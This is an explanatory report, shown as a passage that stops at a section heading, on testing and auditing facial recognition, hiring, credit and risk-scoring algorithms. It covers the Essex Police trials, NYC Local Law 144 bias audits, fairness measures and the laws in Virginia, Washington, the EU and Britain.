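Unequal recognition can still be unfair. If Black people are over-represented on a watchlist, their share of the stops rises further. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth quote the criminologist Matt Bland, one of the trial's researchers, as saying that the finding "warrants further investigation". The force says its records show no disparity after an alert, but those records cannot include the wanted people whom the cameras missed. The force also does not routinely record the ethnic make-up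 of its watchlists.

The trial also produced six false matches. Four involved Black participants, who accounted for only 23.8% of the 2,251 observations. If false matches fell at random, four or more out of six would involve Black participants about 3% of the time. However, one person could account for several of the six. The Cambridge researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. Essex Police nevertheless stated in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that neither of its two studies had found evidence of disproportionate false matches.

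### Why the second test reached another conclusion

In the second study, the National Physical Laboratory tested the software on the 2022 street video, and the software recognised 89% of the volunteers. The conditions were favourable because the laboratory had photographed the volunteers for the watchlist on the day they walked past the cameras and had asked them not to look down at their phones.

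Its results differed between groups in the same direction as Cambridge's. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of White men, the highest and lowest rates of any group. But a test across all six combinations of sex and ethnicity gave a p-value of 0.15, so the National Physical Laboratory concluded that the differences were not statistically significant and that the software was equitable at that setting.

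That does not show that the system recognises all groups equally well. The test covered six groups, most of which had similar rates. Comparing only Black men with White men, using the laboratory's averages and standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.002. The difference would narrowly remain significant after a strict adjustment for all 15 possible pairs of groups. However, more Black volunteers attended on the day at Piccadilly Circus when recognition was best, which explains part of the gap. Between Black and White volunteers overall, the gap was only about 3 percentage points. Groups can also differ less when a system recognises nine people in ten than when it recognises half.

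The laboratory recorded seven false alerts at that threshold, all from three volunteers. The published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of them in about ten walks. A person who looks like somebody on the list may therefore face repeated stops while most people face none.

At a threshold of 50 with the full list of 180,000, the false alert rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for White people, and the variation between groups was statistically significant. Lowering the threshold slightly narrows the gap between Black and White men in correct matches but creates a gap in false alerts.

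The Essex Data Ethics Committee (2025), an advisory body, told Essex Police to consider both studies and to ask the two research teams together why their results differed. When the force published its summary in May 2026, it noted that environmental conditions affect recognition but did not otherwise explain the difference between 51% and 89%.

### The pause and the restart

Essex stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025. Jennings attributes the pause to the Cambridge findings and to three false alerts in the previous nine days. The first came from a 1.9-kilobyte watchlist image, which the system should have rejected. The second scored 55.19, just above the threshold. The third involved a large image of a missing child in profile, which scored 75.46 against a passer-by who looked very similar. The force's procedure lists image quality as the cause of all three, which explains the first better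 than the others. The pause became widely known only in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published an audit.

The force now rejects watchlist photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. The software now searches for a match only when a live face measures at least 60 pixels, up from 50. Corsight, the supplier, also changed the algorithm to reduce the gap in recognition, but the only evidence of improvement the force gives is the company's own claim.

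Essex kept its threshold at 55 on the advice of Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser. He said raising the threshold risked missing dangerous offenders, and that the 1.7% gain in identifications from lowering the threshold to 51 might not justify 0.23% more false alarms.

Essex Police resumed live facial recognition deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, which covers a company announcement, reports that by the summer the cameras had scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, leading to 57 arrests and no reported false matches. Before the pause, the force had counted four false alerts in 2.59 million faces. At that rate, scanning 353,000 faces would more likely than not produce no false alerts, so it is too early to tell whether the changes helped.

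### How a low error rate can make most alerts wrong

The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. This is a realistic number, since Essex's cameras raised about 14 alerts per 100,000 faces. With a list of 18,000 images and a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory's figures are a recognition rate of 89.3% and a false alert rate of 1 in 5,700. That gives

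correct alerts: 20 × 0.893 ≈ 18

false alerts: 99,980 × 1/5,700 ≈ 18

Half the alerts are wrong, even though the system correctly ignores 99.98% of the people who are not on the list. The same calculation at other thresholds gives

| Threshold | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 19 | 120 | 87% |
| 50 | 18 | 53 | 74% |
| 55 | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 60 | 17 | 5 | 22% |

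At a threshold of 55, 9% of alerts would be wrong if 200 of the passers-by were wanted, and 80% would be wrong if five were. The share of wrong alerts also rises when the system misses more wanted people. At the recognition rate found in Chelmsford, the 20 wanted people would produce only ten correct alerts, and 63% of all alerts would be wrong.

The College of Policing, which issues national guidance, suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000. A system just inside that limit would raise about 100 false alerts in this crowd, and about 85% of its alerts would be wrong.

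The journalist Tony Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that something similar happened in the Metropolitan Police's early trials, in which only eight of 42 matches were correct. By 2024, only 2.1% of the force's alerts were false. Shorter lists also reduce false alerts. With 1,800 images instead of 18,000, the 18 false alerts in the example would fall to about two.

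### What police and shops would have to record

A force's published error rate depends on what it counts. Essex Police distinguishes a false alert, which an operator rejects on screen, from a confirmed false alert, which officers discover after approaching someone. The laboratory's results imply roughly 50 false alerts in 2.59 million faces with a list of 2,000, but the force reported four. The laboratory's estimate is based on only seven alerts and may be too high. Operators may also have rejected dozens of alerts that are not in the force's total. After the restart, 30 of the 173 alerts led to no intervention, and some of those may have been false matches.

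A deployer would have to publish the number of faces scanned and the outcome of every alert, including those an operator rejected, to establish the actual false alert rate. It would also have to state the threshold, the software version and the length of the watchlist. Essex's operators already log all alerts, and the force publishes the number of alerts, engagements and arrests after each deployment, so adding the rejected alerts should take little work.

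Missed matches are harder to count, because the police do not know which wanted people walked past. A force can put volunteers on the watchlist and send them past the cameras from time to time, as the Cambridge researchers did. It can also rerun its video at a lower threshold, as Essex did after its first false alert, in Southend in October 2024. The system had flagged five people that day, one of them wrongly. At a threshold of 40, it flagged four more, who appeared to be on the watchlist. If they were, the system had correctly flagged four wanted people and missed at least four, which is close to the Cambridge result. Essex normally deletes its footage within 31 days, so it has to do these reruns promptly.

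Essex now reviews its alerts and their outcomes every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity. To calculate an error rate for each group, it would also need to know how many people from that group walked past. Classifying every face would be a further intrusion, but staff could estimate the proportions from a sample of the video.

A shop would need the same records, which Rite Aid did not keep. For retrospective searches, police forces would have to record the threshold, the candidates returned and whether investigators confirmed or ruled out each one. With those records, the police chiefs could have checked how many of the leads they lost in 2024 were real.

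## How can a hiring, credit or benefits algorithm be audited?

Someone who audits a scoring system can rarely check its results against known correct answers, as a laboratory can when it tests face recognition on photographs of people whose identities it knows. People disagree about the right answer, such as what makes a good employee, and nobody sees how a rejected person would have turned out.

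Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and grants 600, and 540 of those borrowers repay. The bank knows that it misjudged 60 people, but not how many of the 400 it refused would have repaid. If 100 would have, the bank turned away 16% of its reliable applicants (100 of 640). If 300 would have, it turned away 36% (300 of 840). The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of the people its software rejects, but it would lose money on some of them.

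Benefits agencies have the same difficulty with fraud, which they mostly find among the claimants they choose to investigate. Records gathered this way can also bias the software trained on them. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of police who concentrate on certain ethnic groups and neighbourhoods. Their records over-represent people from those groups and areas, so a model trained on the records will rate these people as more likely to commit crime.

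Most audits of scoring systems compare outcomes for different groups and do not assess whether each decision was correct. New York City requires this kind of comparison for hiring software.

### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. It covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or artificial intelligence to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation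 per day. The law applies to employers and employment agencies, not to the companies that sell the software, although plaintiffs are suing one vendor, Workday, under other laws.

The law applies only to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as an employer relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer who gives the software 60% of the weight and the interview 40% needs an audit, but would not need one if the weights were reversed.

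### Working out the impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Then

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These figures come from the department's own worked example of a tool that screens CVs:

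| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The usual test is the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate, the guidelines generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages the group whether or not the employer intended it. The ratio is 0.84 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Native American women, so only the second is below the threshold.

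The rule does not account for group size. If the employer had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio for Native American women would have been 0.90. A standard significance test on the gap between Native American women and White men gives a p-value of about 0.4, so chance could easily explain it. The gap between Black and White applicants, which the rule does not flag, has a p-value of about 0.009.

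An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do. The summary must still give the group's numbers and selection rate and justify the omission. Even this simple arithmetic can go wrong. The department's table by race shows the employer selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.97, but the Hispanic figures in its table by race and sex add up to 172 of 395, which would make the ratio 0.84.

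Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. In another of the department's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and White applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58. Under this law, the employer may keep using the tool once it has published that figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What the ratio misses

An impact ratio does not measure whether the software picks suitable people. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would have a ratio close to 1.00 for every large group. The law also does not require figures on age or disability.

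For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers often interview far fewer than half of their applicants, so this measure can hide a large gap in who gets interviewed. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

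Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the auditor has to leave them out. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and found that 83% lacked such data for some applicants. They calculated how much this could matter. If x people are missing, and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

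selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

The CV screening example leaves out 250 people. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 170/640 to 420/640, and the impact ratio from 0.51 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they did, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check might really be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resembled the others.

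The data might not come from the employer's own applicants. The law allows several employers to pool their records, and readers often could not tell how much of a published audit reflected the employer that posted it. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. An employer without enough records may use test data, but one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit contained no information about the software.

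### Who has published an audit?

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it mostly covers professional jobs.

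These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that its software plays only a minor part, or may be hiding an unfavourable result. Only the employer knows which. Job seekers have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that the law does not apply to it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. Twenty-three of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions said the law did not apply to them.

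Not publishing an audit can also be cheaper for an employer. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant win a larger discrimination claim. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8, as would be expected if employers were withholding bad results, but this doesn't prove that they were. In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a single audit can contain 20 or more ratios.

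The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring software that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

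The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but when the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer had posted the results. The department had identified all 32 companies from their published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

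The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and check published audits more closely, but it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources. This is a serious weakness, because a job seeker who doesn't know that software rejected them won't know to complain. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a research division for complex investigations. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

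### What auditors can learn from different kinds of access

What an audit can establish depends on what the auditor gets to see.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether changing one detail of an application changes the score | Who really applies, and what the employer does with the scores |
| Model and training data | What the model predicts, from which inputs, and whose past decisions it learned from | How staff act on the results |
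| Records of use | What happened to real applicants, by group, job and stage | Which step caused a gap, if nobody recorded the steps |

An auditor with query access, or black-box access, can submit inputs and see the outputs, but not how the system produces them. For example, the auditor could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least this access. Any difference in the results comes from the system itself, the method works on every type of model, and the developer keeps its trade secrets. However, an auditor cannot learn from queries what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

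*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) argues that auditors should see a model's inner workings, code, training data and internal test results in addition to its outputs. Sometimes the list of inputs is revealing enough. Austria's public employment service developed an algorithm that used gender and care obligations, among other inputs, to sort unemployed people into three tiers.

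Access to the model matters more for some tasks than for others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups. They then trained an auditing program to estimate the gap, and varied the program's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the model it could access. More queries and a larger program improved the estimates more than access to the model's inner layers did.

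In a second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive in detecting this. An auditor may be able to measure an honest company's system from outside, but will need to look inside to catch a company that tampers with the evidence. The models were tiny and the data artificial, so the size of these effects in commercial hiring software is unknown.

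Records of use can reveal disparities that do not show up in an overall impact ratio. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined five years of records from Barcelona's public employment agency, covering about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. Agency staff search for candidates with a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send employers a shortlist. Overall, men and women fared equally well. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the rate of men, and for women aged 46 to 55 the ratio was 0.77. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but did not appear in the records.

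The records could not show what caused these gaps. TalentClue did not disclose how it matches and ranks people. The agency did not record which candidates the platform left out of the search results, which keywords its staff used, or why they chose one person over another. It also did not systematically record whom the employers hired. The data did not include skills or experience, so some of the difference may reflect the candidates' qualifications. An agency that wants a more useful audit would have to start keeping these records years in advance.

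### How independent is the auditor?

Under the New York rule, an auditor is not independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or if they work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Cen and Alur call an auditor hired this way an external auditor, and use "third-party auditor" only for those the audited company has not hired, such as regulators and journalists. Some laws do not require even an external auditor. In the EU's conformity assessments, for example, many developers check their own systems.

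For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in the New York audits. Many had audited companies they already did business with, and some early audits were done by another department of the same employer. Several auditors also sold advice on data or compliance, which two of them described as more lucrative than the audits. American law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, because an auditor who hopes for further work has a reason to go easy on the client. Some interviewees, however, said that working closely with a client had given them better data.

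The employer and the vendor usually control the data. Vendors resisted sharing it, and confidentiality agreements sometimes prevented them from doing so. One auditor said that, with so little guidance on sampling, a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half of its applicants were women. Ratios calculated from such data can be meaningless even when the auditor is honest and the arithmetic is correct.

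The employer also decides what the public sees. Since the city keeps no central collection of audits, an employer can take one down or replace it with the next year's at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish and keep it. That would stop employers from removing bad results, but it would not reveal audits they never submitted. Auditors would need a duty to report those to the agency directly.

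Auditors from outside the company also depend on funding. Galdón-Clavell, who works for the auditing firm Eticas, was free to publish results unflattering to the Barcelona agency, but the funding terms restricted the study to bias and fairness. The study identified possible privacy and governance problems but did not pursue them.

### Why "fair" needs a definition

Even an independent auditor with complete records must decide what to measure. The best-known dispute over this choice concerns COMPAS, the risk-scoring program at issue in the Loomis case. In 2016, ProPublica journalists examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as White people to have received a higher-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's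 race, a property called calibration.

Both claims can be true at once, as a simplified example shows. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 will reoffend, and in another group of 1,000, 300 will. These shares, 50% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. The software labels each person high or low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 750 | 250 |
| Of these, reoffend | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
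| Labelled low risk | 250 | 750 |
| Of these, reoffend | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| People who do not reoffend but were labelled high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| People who reoffend but were labelled low risk | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The labels are perfectly calibrated, since in both groups people labeled "high risk" have a 60% chance of reoffending and people labeled "low risk" have a 20% chance. But a person who will not reoffend is about four times as likely to be labeled high risk in Group A as in Group B.

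Now suppose the developer changes the software so that it wrongly labels 20% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders in each group. It labels 500 people in Group A high risk, of whom 400 reoffend, and 380 people in Group B, of whom 240 reoffend. The error rates are equal, but "high risk" now means an 80% chance of reoffending in Group A and 63% in Group B. A judge who gave the label the same weight for everyone would be too harsh on Group B.

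No adjustment can satisfy both measures. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of its reoffenders whom the software labels high risk, and f the share of its non-reoffenders whom it labels high risk. The proportion of high-risk people who reoffend is then

pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

If the true positive rate (t) and false positive rate (f) are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate (p) must have a higher proportion of correct flags among the people flagged. The error rates and this proportion can all be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the software makes no mistakes. The base rates are open to dispute, because the available records show arrests or charges, which depend partly on whom the police choose to watch.

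The impact ratio is a third measure. If a low-risk label is the favourable outcome, the calibrated software gives it to 25% of Group A and 75% of Group B, for a ratio of 0.33. The version with equal error rates gives it to 50% and 62%, for a ratio of 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule. A law that required risk scores to be "fair" without specifying a measure would let each developer choose one that its product passes. Local Law 144 specifies the impact ratio, which an employer can calculate without knowing how anyone performed in the job. The published audits therefore cannot show whether a tool is calibrated or has equal error rates across groups.

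## Which laws require independent testing?

Lawmakers have tried four ways of getting these systems tested. A law can set a minimum score on a named test, require the developer to open the system to outside testers, or require an assessment before the system goes on sale. It can also give public bodies a general duty to avoid discrimination, which they can hardly fulfil without testing.

| Design | Example | Who tests | Pass mark | Position in December 2026 |
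|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum score | Virginia's police law of 2022 | NIST | 98% true positives | Expired |
| Access for testers | Washington State's law of 2020 | Any independent tester | None | In force |
| Assessment before sale | EU AI Act, Article 43 | The developer or an outside body | The Act's requirements | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| Equality duty | Britain's Equality Act 2010 | The public body, or a tester it hires | None | In force |

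### Virginia's minimum score

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) required police face recognition software to achieve at least 98% true positives on "one or more datasets" in a NIST report, with "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors had to supply new NIST results every year. The law permitted 14 listed uses, such as identifying suspects, missing people and the dead. It replaced a 2021 ban on local and campus police buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it. The ban did not apply to the State Police (Insurance Journal, 2022).

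Marcia Price, a state delegate who opposed the change, cited the case of Robert Williams. Detroit police arrested Williams, who is Black, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to grainy footage of a theft from a watch store. According to Price, when Williams denied the theft, an officer told him that the computer said he did it. A minimum score does not stop an officer from trusting a false match, but the act also restricted how police could use matches. They could not use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, although a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence. An operator who ran an unauthorised search committed a crime.

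A minimum score keeps weak software out of use without requiring every small police department to run its own test. But Virginia's minimum applies to true positives, which measure only how often the software finds people who are in the database. The Cognitec algorithm used on Britain's Police National Database would easily have met a 98% minimum in the National Physical Laboratory's test, despite its high rate of false matches for Black women. Only the Virginia act's requirement of "minimal" variation could have excluded it, and the act did not define "minimal".

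The state's purchasing office had to turn these words into a list of approved products. Under the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), an algorithm qualified if it reached 98% true positives on five datasets in NIST's one-to-one test or on three in its one-to-many test. This was stricter than the act's single-dataset requirement, which *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* had criticised as a weak protection for people of colour. An algorithm could qualify for searching a police database through the one-to-one test alone, which involved no searching. The one-to-many results came from searches with a threshold of zero, which always return somebody, so they could not show how often an algorithm would wrongly report a match. The directive also gave no figure for acceptable differences between groups.

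Two of the approved algorithms came from Corsight, whose software recognised only about half the people on the watchlist in the Chelmsford trial. These may not be the version Essex uses, and Virginia's act prohibited tracking people live in public. But an algorithm's score on NIST's photographs is a poor guide to how well it will work with a street camera. The directive warned police that fair results also depend on trained examiners and sound investigations.

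A test score also applies only to the version of the algorithm that was tested. The supplier of the State Police's software updated the algorithm automatically during routine maintenance. The purchasing office left it to each force to ask its vendor whether it was using the approved version.

Nobody can say how well the law worked, because the police hardly used facial recognition. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found no department that had reported using it in 2023 or 2024. Of the 154 departments surveyed, 151 said they had not used it. Two of the other three had withheld their data because of continuing investigations, and the third did not know it had to report. Departments that had never considered the technology cited a lack of money (67) far more often than the difficulty of complying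 with the state's policy or reporting requirements (eight). The State Police also reported no use, and gave up their software in March 2024.

The act expired on 1 July 2026 under its final clause. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for prosecutors and police, records the expiry but describes the old rule as 98% "across all demographic groups", a much stronger protection than the legislature had enacted. For campus police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* has gone back to its 2021 wording, so they need a statute that expressly authorises the technology. The 2022 act had replaced the same wording for local police, so its expiry should restore it for them too. The section for the State Police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, was new in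 2022 and had no earlier text to restore, so they now seem to have neither a ban nor a minimum score.

### Washington's access for outside testers

Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Performance differences across subpopulations* (2020), a state or local agency that deploys face recognition must require the developer to offer an application programming interface (a connection through which another program can submit images and receive results) or some other technical means of independent testing. Testers can then measure accuracy and look for unfair differences by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender, age or disability. If they find "material" differences, the developer has 90 days to draw up and carry out a plan to reduce them. The legislature has not amended the section since 2020.

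This is the black-box access that Cen and Alur think every auditor should have, and it makes an audit like Gender Shades possible for software that only government agencies use. A university team with a good collection of photographs could find a gap that neither the developer nor the police had looked for. It could also measure something that a fixed benchmark leaves out, such as false matches among Black women.

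But the law doesn't require anyone to carry out such a test, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 at least requires employers to commission an audit. Testers must find their own photographs, because agencies have no duty to supply any. Developers choose how to give testers access and don't have to disclose proprietary data. The results describe the algorithm but don't show which threshold or watchlist an agency uses.

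The provision on repairs creates another difficulty. It requires testers to disclose their method and data in enough detail for the developer to reproduce the whole test, so that the developer can fix any fault. This is fair to the developer, who may doubt the result, but it also lets the developer train the next version on the test photographs. A tester would therefore need a second, undisclosed set of photographs to check whether a repair had worked.

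A separate section of the Revised Code of Washington, *Testing* (2020), covers some of what outside testers miss. It requires an agency to test face recognition "in operational conditions" before using it to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Such a test could have exposed the low recognition rate in Chelmsford before the first deployment. However, the agency tests its own system, and the section sets no standard for the result. Akin Gump's *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law* points out that the law has no means of enforcement if an agency responds inadequately to an independent test.

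### Who assesses a system under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act classifies many biometric and algorithmic decision systems as "high-risk", including those used for remote biometric identification, hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control. The category excludes one-to-one verification that only confirms a person is who they claim to be. The developer of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it or putting it into use, and Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. The 2026 amendment changed parts of the article, but its basic division of responsibility for assessments dates from 2024.

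Developers of most high-risk systems that do not use biometrics, including hiring and credit software, assess their own compliance through a procedure called internal control. They check that their quality management and technical documentation meet the Act's requirements, and that they designed the system as the documentation describes. In the Act's preamble, legislators explained that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience in product safety and these systems posed different risks.

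Biometric systems can need an outside assessor, depending on technical standards. A harmonised standard is one that the EU recognises as a way of meeting a law's requirements. As the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* sets out, a developer that has applied the relevant standards may choose between internal control and a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The Commission can also write "common specifications" to serve in place of standards. The developer loses the choice, and must go to a notified body, if

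- neither standards nor common specifications exist,
- it has not applied them, or has applied a standard only in part, or
- the EU has published the standard with a restriction, in which case the outside assessment covers the restricted part.

A notified body examines the developer's quality management and documentation, and monitors the quality system after approving it. It can run its own tests if it finds the developer's inadequate, but unlike a laboratory, it does not have to repeat every measurement. The developer normally chooses the notified body, as New York employers choose their auditors. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator fills this role, so the developer cannot look for a lenient assessor. This safeguard does not apply if the developer qualifies for internal control and chooses it.

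An assessment before sale should catch a developer that never measured its system's error rates or cannot say where its training data came from. It comes too early to catch the deployer's mistakes, such as Essex Police loading a 1.9-kilobyte photograph onto a watchlist.

### The delay to December 2027

None of this applies yet. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The delay comes from the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025. Parliament and the Council approved that part in June 2026, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) published it on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's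 *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that Parliament's official reason for the delay was to ensure that "necessary standards and support measures" were in place. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led the negotiations for Parliament, said the changes made the rules "more workable in practice". This argument has some merit, because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a number, and different fairness measures can rank the same two systems differently. Without a standard, two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same product, and a developer could not know in advance what it had to show.

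One objection to the postponement is that people will still be scored and scanned in the meantime. Developers can sell hiring or credit software in Europe for sixteen more months without any assessment under the Act.

The rules for existing products make this worse. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Hiring software that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid assessment for years, while an identical product launched a month later could not. This rewards developers for launching early and changing little. Systems intended for public authorities, such as police and benefits software, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified.

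Missing standards are also a weaker reason for delaying the duties for biometrics than for other systems, because under Article 43 their absence leads to more outside scrutiny. If the duties had started in August 2026 with neither standards nor common specifications, every developer of a new remote face recognition system would have needed an outside assessment. Once standards arrive, developers that follow them can assess their own systems. The delay may therefore reduce the number of biometric systems that outsiders examine.

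Another part of the amendment makes it easier to test for bias, though it does not require anyone to do so. Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires data on people's ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to other AI systems and models, where the use is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards such as access controls and timely deletion.

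### Britain's equality duty

Britain has no statute on testing face recognition, but a court has derived something close to one from general equality law. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over live face recognition in Cardiff. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached human rights, equality and data protection law, according to Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework*.

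On equality, the court held that the force had broken the law because it had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, which the judges found understandable, but they held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. A public body that cannot find out whether a system discriminates may therefore be breaking the law even if nobody has shown that it does.

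Parliament did not have to anticipate face recognition for the duty to apply to it, and the ruling's reasoning can also apply to a council's software for detecting benefit fraud. Because the duty continues after purchase, it can also cover the thresholds and watchlists that an assessment before sale misses.

The Bridges ruling did not specify a sample size, error rate or measure of fairness that would make testing sufficient. The public sector equality duty concerns how a public body reaches its decision, so a police force may learn of a disparity, consider it and keep using the technology. A failure to comply usually has consequences only if someone discovers it and goes to court. Essex Police started using live face recognition four years after the ruling and commissioned its own trial only later. The duty does not apply to shops, which are not public bodies.

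The Home Office also requires independent testing of the face recognition algorithms it funds. This can stop a bad national system before police start using it. However, the rule does not cover software that a force buys from its own budget, and ministers can drop a funding condition more easily than they can repeal a statute.

### The plan for a British statute

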